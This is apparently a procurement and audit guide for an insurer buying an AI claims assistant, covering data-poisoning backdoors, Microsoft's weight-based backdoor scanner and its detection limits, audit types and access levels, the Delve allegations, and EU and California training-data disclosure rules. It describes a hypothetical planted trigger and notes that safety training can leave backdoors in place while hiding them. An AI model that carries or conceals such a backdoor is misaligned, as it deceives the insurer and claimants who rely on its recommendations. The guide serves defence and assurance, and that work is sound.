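Testers without the training data can sometimes get a model to reproduce parts of it. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this to build a backdoor scanner. It runs the model without retraining it, and testers don't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

Microsoft says the scanner relies on three signals. One concerns attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. When a trigger is present, its tokens are linked mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. On a plot, this looks like two separate triangles. The trigger also makes the output less varied. A model can normally start a poem about joy in many ways, but when the trigger is present it gives only one answer.

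Another signal is that poisoned models memorise the data used to plant the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini and compared them with that data. The training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. The remaining signal is that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover every character.

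The scan has four steps. First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues the text and often reproduces memorized examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.

Next it removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar outputs, and looks for strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. The search then uses the strings from the largest group.

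The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each one before a few ordinary questions. Each candidate x gets a score, averaged over the questions p:

L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·E(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A is the attention that flows from the question to the candidate, E mainly measures how varied the output is, and D rises with the probability of the model's normal answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A real trigger should make all three parts small, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

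Finally, it compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. For backdoors with a fixed output, it checks whether the answers to 24 different questions become alike. For backdoors in code, it checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of code with known kinds of security hole.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also did better than two earlier scanners on all four model families in the comparison, though the researchers had poisoned the models in that comparison themselves.

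A clean scan does not prove that a model has no backdoor. The five missed models with a fixed output had final scores close to zero, so the insurer would see the same result as for a clean model. Either the trigger was missing from the raw material, or it did not rank among the ten best candidates.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss others, such as triggers that a developer adds to mark a model as its own. Backdoors that depend on meaning instead of fixed text are harder to detect. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers from toy models but not in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which appeared after the scanner, found that only one of 512 unprompted outputs from a model with this kind of backdoor was related to the backdoor.

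The claims assistant would probably need an adapted version of the scanner. It chooses between three recommendations, so its answers to 24 claims may be alike even without a trigger, and a trigger could not reduce their variety much. The supplier could instead measure how much each candidate trigger raises the share of quick payments. It should first try the adapted scanner on a copy of the assistant with a planted backdoor, because Microsoft's detection rates come from different tasks.

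The scanner also needs the model's weights. A supplier that fine-tuned an open-weight model has them and can run the scan. If the supplier instead fine-tuned a private model through the upstream developer's online service, it may not have the weights, in which case only the upstream developer can run the scan.

### What a useful test report contains

NIST's framework gives no template for a test report, but the text on the measure function goes some way towards one. It calls for measures of uncertainty and documented results, and its subcategories add a record of the test sets, metrics and tools, and test conditions similar to those of actual use. For the claims assistant, a report on a search for backdoors could contain these entries, with invented figures:

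| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An employee of the data broker plants claims that link a name to quick payment, and claimants later use the name |
| Model version | Version 2.1, weights with the hash 6b35, with the same instructions and filters that customers get |
| Testers' access | The weights and all 100,000 training claims, for three weeks |
| Number of attempts | 6,000 garage names in ten claims each, with one attempt per claim |
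| Attack success rate | One suspicious name, which led to quick payment in 12 of 200 further claims, or 6% (95% interval: 3.5% to 10.2%) |
| Fixes and retests | The supplier removed 40 training claims, retrained the assistant as version 2.2 and tested it on 200 new claims |

The threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can change and what they want. Without it, the insurer can't tell whether the testers considered the broker or only rude customers. The version matters because a supplier may test one model and ship another, so the hash in the report should match the one in the provenance record.

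A test that finds no backdoor is stronger evidence when the testers had more access. Testers who have the weights can run a scanner, and those who have the training data can list possible triggers. Testers who can only type into the finished product have to guess, so the insurer should give little weight to a statement like "our experts found no backdoor" if the experts had only that access. The insurer should also ask whether the experts were the supplier's own staff.

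The number of attempts changes the meaning of a success rate. If an attack works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries it 32 times on the same input has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. One supplier could report 2% and another 48% for the same weakness. The figure the insurer needs depends on how often an attacker can try. A claimant can submit a given claim only once or twice before someone notices, so the rate per attempt is closer to the insurer's actual risk.

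A rate should also come with a margin of error. The 12 successes in 200 trials in the table could easily have been 8 or 17 with a different set of claims. The table's interval uses the Wilson score formula, which Bullwinkel and colleagues also used to calculate 95% intervals for how often partial triggers worked. With 20 trials instead of 200, the interval around a similar rate would be too wide to be very useful.

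It is as important to ask about fixes as about failures. A supplier can train the model on the exact inputs that caused trouble, run them again and report that every problem is solved, even if the cause remains. "Sleeper Agents" found that training on provoked failures left the backdoor in place and made it harder to find. A retest is more convincing if the testers use new inputs and the supplier has removed the cause, in this case the 40 claims.

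### What zero failures can support

Many reports contain no failures at all. Suppose the supplier ran the assistant on 1,000 claims and found no wrongful quick payment. The formula for random samples of training data works here too. The highest failure rate p that still has a 5% chance of producing no failure in n independent trials follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, an insurer that handles 200,000 claims a year could still make up to 600 wrongful quick payments a year. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the supplier would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

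The shortcut also applies to Microsoft's result. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, so 3/n gives an upper limit of 23% for its false-alarm rate, and the exact calculation gives 21%. The true rate may be much lower, but 13 models are too few to show it. That uncertainty would matter to a company that scans hundreds of models and has to investigate every alarm.

Trials should be counted separately only if they are independent. A red team that writes 20 attacks and has a program reword each one 50 times has 1,000 inputs, but it may have learned little more than it would have from the original 20. The insurer should ask how many different attacks the red team tried, as well as how many runs it made.

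Even with independent trials, the limit applies only to inputs of the kind the testers sampled. If they drew the 1,000 claims at random from last year's files, and the garage appeared in one file in 20,000, there is a 95% chance that none of the test claims named it. The assistant could then pass the test and still recommend quick payment whenever a claim named the garage. The 0.3% limit would be correct for last year's claims but might not hold after the sale, because whoever planted the backdoor could name the garage on every claim that he or his friends submit.

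### Questions to send

The insurer should ask these about the finished assistant, and ask the supplier to pass them on for the upstream model.

| Question | Weak answer | Supporting record | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which version of the NIST AI RMF did you use, what did you test under MEASURE 2.7, and which risks did you record as unmeasured?" | "We are certified to the NIST AI RMF 2.0." | The dated assessment, the test reports behind it and the list of unmeasured risks | Whether the supplier thought of every risk |
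| "Which of your tests looked for hidden triggers, and how did the testers choose the triggers to try?" | "Our red team tested thousands of harmful prompts." | The test plan, with the list of candidate triggers and where they came from | Whether a trigger of another kind exists |
| "Did you scan the weights of the version we are buying, and what share of planted backdoors did the scanner find on a comparable model?" | "The scan was clean." | The scan results with the hash of the weights, and the results for models with known backdoors | Whether the model has a backdoor that the scanner cannot detect |
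| "What could the testers see and change, and how long did they have?" | "Leading experts tested the system." | The testers' instructions, with dates and access rights | What an attacker with more time or access could do |
| "How many different inputs did you try, how many times each, how many attacks succeeded, and what is the upper 95% limit?" | "No attack succeeded." | The test log, with a description of how the testers chose the inputs | The failure rate on inputs unlike those in the test |
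| "What did you change after each failure, and did you retest the new version with attacks it had not seen?" | "We have resolved all findings." | The list of failures, the change made for each, and the retest results by version | Whether the change removed the cause or only hid it from the test |

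## Questions about third-party audits and certificates

The supplier has written or chosen nearly every record the insurer has seen so far. An outside auditor can compare those records with what the supplier does, so a supplier may answer a question about poisoning with a certificate. But suppliers use the word "audit" for at least four kinds of examination, and an auditor can complete three of them without opening the file of 100,000 claims.

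### Four examinations called an audit

A supplier may hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An auditor from a certification body reads the supplier's documents and interviews staff to check whether they follow the documented procedures. The certificate confirms that the management system meets the standard within a certain scope, for example "development and support of claims software". The audit assesses how the company manages AI, and the auditor may never test the supplier's AI system itself.

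The standard has an annex of controls, including one on recording data provenance. A certified company lists the controls it applies, and its reasons for leaving out any others, in a statement of applicability. The insurer should ask for that statement as well as the certificate. Even if the supplier applies the provenance control, the assistant could still have the garage backdoor, because the supplier would have recorded the broker's delivery correctly.

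A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report concerns a company's internal controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy, according to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*. An accounting firm writes it. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 people who left the company and check whether the supplier closed their accounts on time. A full Type II report describes each test and lists the cases where a control failed (called exceptions), so the insurer can learn more from it than from a one-page certificate. But a supplier with a perfect report could still have the garage backdoor, because access controls don't stop an authorised broker from delivering false claims.

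In a technical evaluation, the auditor tests the model and reports how it behaved. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. Whether such an evaluation could reveal the garage backdoor depends on which triggers the auditor tried and how they chose them.

Only an inspection of the training data and pipeline directly checks the broker's claims. The auditor reads examples, runs calculations on the whole dataset, follows the cleaning scripts and questions the people who ran them. The insurer will probably get a written report on agreed checks instead of a certificate. These inspections can find things that earlier reviewers missed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content in widely used training datasets. Poisoned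 data could survive even this kind of inspection, because a reviewer can't recognise a false claim just by looking at it, as they can with such content.

### What the auditor is told to check

The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors of companies that train models a list of checks for each of its controls. For the control on independent assessments, the auditor obtains any SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 42001 reports and confirms that they cover the training environment and the data pipelines. The insurer can do the same check at no cost. The scope matters because a supplier can truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report even if the report covers only the servers that customers log in to.

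The auditor checks provenance by verifying that the documents trace the data from its source through cleaning to the model, and that the logs behind them still exist. The auditor checks security testing by making sure that the company tests its models against several kinds of attack, including poisoning, and acts on the findings. Anyone who fixes a model after an audit should test it again.

The Cloud Security Alliance has a sensible way to deal with a supplier that shows an auditor only its best model. The auditor asks for a complete inventory of the models the supplier built or changed during the audit period and checks it against the training logs for missing models. The auditor then picks a representative sample from the inventory and confirms that each model in it went through adversarial testing before release. But the sample may not include the insurer's version. If the supplier has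 12 models and the auditor picks three at random, there is a one-in-four chance that the insurer's version is among them, and no chance if the supplier trained that version after the audit.

Exceptions to the company's own rules are also worth checking. Under the guidelines, a company should record each exception with a reason, an approval and an expiry date; unvetted training datasets are given as an example. Suppose the supplier's policy requires screening of every delivery, but a manager waived it for one batch of claims because the release was late. Someone who read only the policy would not learn about the waiver, because it would appear only in the exception file.

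Most of these checks establish only that a practice exists, and the Cloud Security Alliance leaves much to the auditor's professional judgment. In its guidelines for AI customers, the alliance advises buyers to state their audit requirements for vendors in procurement policies and contracts. An insurer that wants the auditor to plant 250 false claims and count how many the screening removes has to request that test in those documents before the supplier commissions the audit.

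### How access limits what an auditor can find

Casper and colleagues classify audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and intermediate computations, and can fine-tune the model. Many arrangements fall between these two, with the developer revealing part of the model's inner workings. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

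They argue against relying on outputs partly because nobody can try every input, so such tests are unreliable for finding backdoors. They add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault, and that an auditor who does find a fault by testing outputs learns little about its cause.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also alter the model's internal representations directly, which may expose faults, including backdoors, that are hard to find by typing prompts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still developing many of these methods. Their paper surveys published techniques and does not report a trial in which auditors with different access searched the same model for the same fault. Microsoft's backdoor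 scanner, which appeared two years later and needs the weights, further supports their argument.

However, access to a model's weights does not give an auditor the training data. Casper and colleagues' comparison lists evaluating the data as requiring outside-the-box access, and they note that access to training data helps auditors investigate poisoning. An auditor could have every weight of the assistant and never learn that 250 claims named one garage, so a "white-box audit" may be less complete than it sounds to a buyer.

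*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access lets auditors test the outputs customers will get, works on any type of model, and poses less risk to the developer than deeper access. This is a good reason to keep output tests in every audit, since an auditor who examines only a file of weights may be studying a version that nobody uses. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access, but a search for poisoned data is surely one such case.

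Suppose the insurer could send three auditors to the supplier for two weeks each. The first can use only the finished assistant, runs 5,000 old claims through it and sees nothing odd. The second has the weights and uses an adapted scanner, which may or may not find the garage's name. The third has the training claims and can talk to the staff. She tabulates decisions by garage, notices one whose quick payments rose sharply with the 3 March delivery, and asks the data manager who supplied those claims. She still has to test the assistant with the garage's name to find out whether it learned the pattern.

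The first auditor could truthfully write "we found no evidence of data poisoning", and so could the second if the scanner failed. Casper and colleagues conclude that interpreting an audit's results properly requires knowing what access the auditor had and what methods it used. A report that omits these details gives the insurer little more assurance than the supplier's own word.

### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

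*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling audits with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which describes how much the auditor sees and how much they still take on trust. The scale is meant for frontier developers, the companies with the most capable general-purpose models, so it applies more readily to the insurer's upstream developer than to its supplier. Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain.

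| Level | Length | Access to training data | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Signed statements about the training process | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Subsets of the data and samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
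| AAL-3 | Several years | The data, with cryptographic provenance records | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The data, with tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They counted a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, among its first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if developers and auditors agreed on methods and on how to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 could be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

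From an AAL-1 audit, the insurer therefore learns what the upstream developer said about its training data. At AAL-2 the auditor sees some of the data, but a random subset of the pre-training text would contain very few poisoned documents, if any. For the supplier's 100,000 claims, the auditor could easily ask for the whole set. Who draws the subset also matters, because the auditor at this level assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them, and a supplier with something to hide would choose the examples itself.

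The scale mostly measures how hard it would be for the audited company to mislead its auditor. The insurer has a different problem, since the supplier may be honest and not know about the garage. An auditor could rule out any deception by the supplier and still certify a poisoned dataset, because neither of them knew it was poisoned. A high level of assurance helps with poisoning only if the auditor also used the access to look for it.

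Poisoning can also go unchecked when two auditors split the work. Brundage and colleagues name it as a security risk specific to AI, and they want a lead auditor to make sure there is no gap between the assessment of such risks and ordinary security work. Without a lead auditor, the firm that writes the SOC 2 report may leave training data to the AI specialists, while the specialists assume that the security firm has dealt with tampering.

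Brundage and colleagues also warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company misleads people about the whole. For example, an auditor may examine a developer's main model when the customer uses a smaller variant, or test a configuration that the developer changes the following week. They want auditors to state the model version and settings each finding depends on, and each finding to lapse when these change materially. Under that rule, an audit of version 2.1 of the claims assistant would need review as soon as the supplier retrained it on the broker's next delivery.

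### Trade secrets, security and cost

Suppliers have reasonable grounds for keeping auditors away from data and weights. The claims are confidential, the cleaning methods may distinguish the supplier from its competitors, and stolen weights are hard to recover. Some companies go further and argue that auditors don't need deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union, Google said there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this statement and call it unsubstantiated.

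They suggest that remote auditors work through an interface that lets them run their methods on a model but not copy it. In one version, the developer gives the auditor a mock model and a mock dataset. The auditor uses these to write tests, which the developer then runs on the real model and dataset. The supplier could already do this for the insurer's problem. An auditor would write a short program on invented claims that counts quick payments by garage, and the supplier would run it on the 100,000 real claims and return only the counts. The auditor should watch the run, or at least check that the file's hash matches the one in the provenance record, since otherwise the supplier could run the program on a cleaner file.

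Such interfaces are harder to build for weights. Casper and colleagues point out that some intermediate results could let an auditor reconstruct them, so the two sides need a way to settle disputes over particular requests. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried secure enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though Brundage and colleagues say the trials have so far involved only small systems not in commercial use.

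Supervised access at the supplier's office is less elegant but probably easier. The auditor works in a locked room on the supplier's computers and takes away only notes that the supplier has checked for secrets. Companies considering a merger do something similar when they let a separate team see confidential files and keep that team out of commercial decisions. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

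An insurer can reasonably accept a summary of the audit under a confidentiality agreement, provided that it states the audit's scope, the access the auditor had, the dates and any exceptions. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board read the full report and that outsiders receive a redacted or summarised version. If a company refuses the auditor access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

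Cost is the strongest objection for a small supplier, which can't spend $300,000 to win one customer. But that estimate is for an audit of a frontier system. Checking 100,000 claims for one kind of attack is a far smaller job, and several insurers that buy the same assistant could share the cost. The auditor would then work for the insurers instead of the supplier.

### Who pays the auditor and who may publish

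The supplier normally pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues say the fee must not depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient, because an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to please the supplier. They report that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. They call for urgent research on other ways of paying auditors, with progress towards them by the end of 2026.

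Brundage and colleagues suggest several safeguards for auditor independence. An audit firm should not depend heavily on one client, and other professions often limit a single client's share to 10% or 15% of annual fees. The firm should keep audits strictly separate from consulting, so that it never judges screening it designed for the supplier. The lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company, and anyone moving between the firm and the company should wait for a period before starting the new job. They accept that these rules may need exceptions because so few people have the necessary skills, but the auditor should justify and disclose any exception. They do not count a supplier's internal audit team as independent.

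The supplier usually decides the scope too, and a narrow scope need not be dishonest. The supplier might ask for an audit of "the hosting platform" because that is what its customers have always wanted to know about. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell companies to make sure an assessment covers the components and data they are responsible for, and to verify the assessor's qualifications and independence. Following this guidance for the claims assistant should bring the 100,000 examples into scope.

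According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, and they sometimes do not name the evaluator. A supplier could commission two audits and send the insurer only the better one. The insurer can ask whether the supplier began any other audit in the past two years and what happened to it. A false answer would be a misstatement to a customer, which is riskier for the supplier than not mentioning the audit.

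### The allegations against Delve

In 2026, a dispute arose over whether audit reports for clients of Delve, a compliance start-up, described real work. The allegations come from *Delve*, a post by DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of those clients. DeepDelver writes that a few hundred clients received an email saying that Delve had exposed their audit reports in a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent.

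IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises allegations that auditors' conclusions were generated before the observation period ended, and that controls were marked as effective despite missing evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. If they are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real testing.

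Delve denies the allegations, saying that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also denies supplying pre-filled evidence and describes the material as standard templates. Its founder offered clients free re-tests and audits, according to AIChief's *AI Gateway LiteLLM Cuts Ties with Controversial Delve*. The claims against Delve are still allegations, and Mondaq suspects that such practices are not the norm but adds that nobody can tell how common they are.

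LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models, obtained two security certifications through Delve. Malware that steals login details later compromised the open-source version of its software. LiteLLM then left Delve and planned to seek new certifications with a different auditor. The attack doesn't show whether the earlier certifications were sound, because honest certification reduces the risk of a break-in but doesn't eliminate it.

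Whatever the truth about Delve, the insurer can run a few simple checks on any report it receives. The auditor's signature should be dated after the end of the observation period. The audit firm should confirm by telephone that it wrote the report, using a number the insurer found independently. In light of Delve's defence, the insurer can also ask who gathered the evidence, because the company that prepares the documents and the firm that signs the opinion may each assume the other has checked it. A report with no exceptions needn't be false, but Mondaq advises curiosity when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents.

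### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. These audits could cover the insurer's upstream developer, if it is large enough, but are unlikely to cover a supplier that fine-tunes someone else's model on insurance claims. California's AB 1405 deals with a register of AI auditors. A register may help the insurer check who signed a report, but it can't show what that person examined. The insurer shouldn't treat either measure as a check on training data unless the audit report lists that data in its scope.

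### Questions to send

The supplier can answer these for its own audits, and should forward them to the upstream developer for any audit of the original model.

| Question | Weak answer | Supporting record | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which kind of audit was this, and did its scope include the training data and pipeline behind the version we are buying?" | "We are ISO 42001 certified and SOC 2 compliant." | The certificate with its scope, the statement of applicability and the full SOC 2 report | Whether anything outside the scope is sound |
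| "Could the auditor see the outputs, the weights, the training data and the logs, whom did they interview, and who chose the samples?" | "The auditor had full access." | The auditor's own description of access and methods | Whether there was poison in data the auditor did not sample |
| "What period did the auditor test, when did they sign the report, and what have you changed since then?" | "The certificate is valid until 2028." | The dated report, with a list of later data deliveries and training runs | Whether the controls still work |
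| "Which model version and training set did the auditor examine, and how did they confirm that customers get that version?" | "The audit covers our whole platform." | Hashes in the report that match the provenance record | The state of any later version |
| "Which exceptions did the auditor report, which of your own data rules did you waive, and who verified the fixes?" | "It was a clean report." | The auditor's list of exceptions, the company's file of waivers and the retest results | Whether staff broke a rule without recording it |
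| "Who paid the auditor, who prepared the evidence, what other work does the firm do for you, and may we speak to the auditor directly?" | "A leading independent firm carried it out." | The terms of engagement and the auditor's disclosure of interests | Whether the hope of future work influenced the findings |

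## Questions for suppliers that build on another company's model

The supplier is itself a customer of the upstream developer. It can forward the insurer's questions about the model, but the developer may have thousands of customers and has no contract with the insurer. The insurer will make more progress if it knows which company could answer each question and what the law already requires the developer to document.

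### Who can answer what

| Party | What it can answer | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers that first handled the claims | Whether a claim was real and what their staff decided | What happened to the claims after they sold them |
| Data broker | Whom it bought the claims from and which employees could edit them | Whether its sources were honest |
| Upstream developer | Where it collected the pre-training text, how it filtered the text and how it tested the model | Who wrote most of the text, and why |
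| Supplier | Which model it built on, what happened to the 100,000 claims after they arrived, and how it tested the assistant | What was in the pre-training text |
| The insurer itself | What is in its policy wordings and how the assistant handles its own claims | Almost everything that happened before the sale |

No one can answer some of these questions. For example, the upstream developer knows which pages it downloaded, but not whether the author of a particular page meant to influence a model.

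"We don't know" may be an acceptable answer about the pre-training text, but not about the name and version of the model the supplier built on, or about anything it could have learned by testing that model.

Suppose the insurer notices that the assistant favours one garage. The supplier can give the same claims to the upstream model without the fine-tuning, along with written instructions for sorting them. If the upstream model treats the garage like any other, the poison probably came with the 100,000 claims, but fine-tuning might also have brought out a preference that was already there and didn't show. The supplier can check by fine-tuning the upstream model again without the claims that name the garage. Both tests require the exact version the supplier started from, which it may no longer have.

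### The two documents required by the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, which other companies can adapt to many tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53* (text as of 27 July 2026) requires these developers to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The developers give the authorities a more detailed technical file on request, so the EU's AI Office may have information that the supplier does not.

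The documentation for companies that build on the model is more likely to help the insurer than the other document. *Annex XII* to the Act lists its minimum content, most of which concerns things like the model's licence, size and input format. One item covers the training data, including "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". Curation includes screening, so a developer could describe its poisoning defences here. But it could instead write only a sentence about removing low-quality pages, because the annex doesn't mention poisoning and Article 53 protects trade secrets.

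The supplier has a right to this documentation, but the insurer does not, because it is buying a finished product. Article 53 also attaches confidentiality obligations to whatever a company obtains under it, so the supplier may refuse to pass the document on. The supplier can still tell the insurer whether and when it received the document, and whether the part on curation deals with deliberate tampering. If the supplier never asked for the document, that suggests it did little to examine the model before building on it.

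The developer of a free and open-source model doesn't have to write the documentation if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer publishes the weights and certain other information. This exception doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models. A supplier that built on a smaller open model may therefore have the weights but no documentation, through no fault of its own. The developer still has to publish the summary of training content.

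### What the public summary leaves out

Developers write the summary on a form from the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the form should help rightsholders enforce copyright and help people exercise their data protection rights. The Commission also hopes it will help companies building on a model judge how diverse the model's data is, help researchers study that data, and make markets more competitive. The notice doesn't mention protecting buyers from tampered data.

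These aims determined how much detail the form requires. For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer only has to tick a box and state whether the data is text, images or something else, because the rightsholders already know about the deal. For data from other third parties, such as data intermediaries, the developer has to name the main datasets only if they are publicly known. If the upstream developer had bought text from the insurer's broker, it could probably describe the purchase in general terms without naming the broker.

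The developer has to name large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of their type used in training. For pages it collected itself, it gives the name of its crawler (the program that downloads pages), the months of collection and a list of the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, or less for a small company. A developer that took text from a million domains would list 100,000 of them. If an attacker published 250 documents on a little-known site, that site would probably not be listed. If the attacker posted comments on a popular site, they would be on a listed domain, but the summary would not show that anyone had planted them.

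Developers report the size of the data just as vaguely, choosing between less than one billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The smallest and largest training sets in Souly and colleagues' experiments, at 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, would fall in the same range.

The form has no field for poisoning. The nearest one covers the removal of illegal content, where a developer might mention blocked websites, keywords or classifiers. A web page that praises one garage is legal, so those measures wouldn't remove it. A developer with a good defence against poisoning might describe it in the form's voluntary remarks. But the European Commission chose to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", which is what the insurer most wants to know.

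Still, if news breaks that somebody poisoned a public dataset, the insurer can look for the dataset's name in a completed summary. The summary also gives the months of collection, so a security specialist could check which of the listed domains changed owners during that period and ask the developer whether it looked at them. This would catch only the most visible cases, since large websites seldom let their domain names expire.

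An insurer may find no summary even if the developer has complied with the law. The duty to publish one has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027. These developers may also leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to find. When a developer trains a model further, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially, so the summary may not cover the latest training.

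The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't check whether particular works were in the training data, so the summary is the developer's own account, though a false one could lead to a fine.

A supplier can also become the provider of a new general-purpose model if it changes an existing one enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers companies to guidelines for working out whether this applies to them. If it does, the supplier has to name the original model but only has to summarise the data it used for the change. The insurer would then need to read the original provider's summary as well.

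### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which applies to generative AI systems offered to people in the state. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, lists twelve items that developers must post on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) explains that, according to the legislature's analysis, the law aims to increase transparency so that consumers can compare systems and decide how much to trust them.

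Three of the twelve items could help the insurer a little. The developer has to state when the data was collected and first used. If it collected web pages in 2022 and first trained on them in 2025, the insurer can ask who had access to the files in between. The developer also has to disclose whether it cleaned or otherwise modified the datasets, and why. That item is the closest the law comes to screening, but a developer can comply by writing that it removed duplicates to improve performance.

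The law may also apply to the supplier, because it counts fine-tuning that materially changes how a system works as a substantial modification. The supplier could object that it sells to insurers, not to "members of the public". The definition of that phrase excludes a developer's affiliates and hospital medical staff but doesn't mention business customers, so the insurer should ask the supplier's lawyers how they read it. If they think the law applies, the supplier should already have a page about the broker's claims.

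xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is trying to overturn the law in court. It argues that training datasets are trade secrets and that forcing a company to reveal them amounts to taking its property without compensation. On 5 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI hadn't shown what made its own datasets distinctive, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out.

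xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Ten days later the court had still not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. For now, xAI has to comply.

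It is unclear how strictly California will enforce AB 2013. Mondaq notes that the law has no enforcement provision of its own, so the state's attorney general would have to act under a general law on unfair competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless posted disclosures. An insurer whose supplier builds on one of their models can search the relevant page for words such as "poisoning", "tampering" and "backdoor" in a few minutes. If none appear, the developer may still have defences against such attacks, because the law doesn't require developers to describe them.

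### How much developers disclose about training data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough idea of which upstream developers will have anything to tell the supplier. Researchers at several American universities use it to assess how much the makers of large general-purpose models disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average was 40.69 points. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented this third edition as current.

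The companies did worse on data than on most other subjects. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, such as its five largest sources of each kind. Five more cover the data's properties, such as its size, its mix of languages and whether a third party can access it directly.

| Developer and model | Public weights? | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
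| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 92% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | No | 58% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | 33% | 20% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | 33% | 0% |
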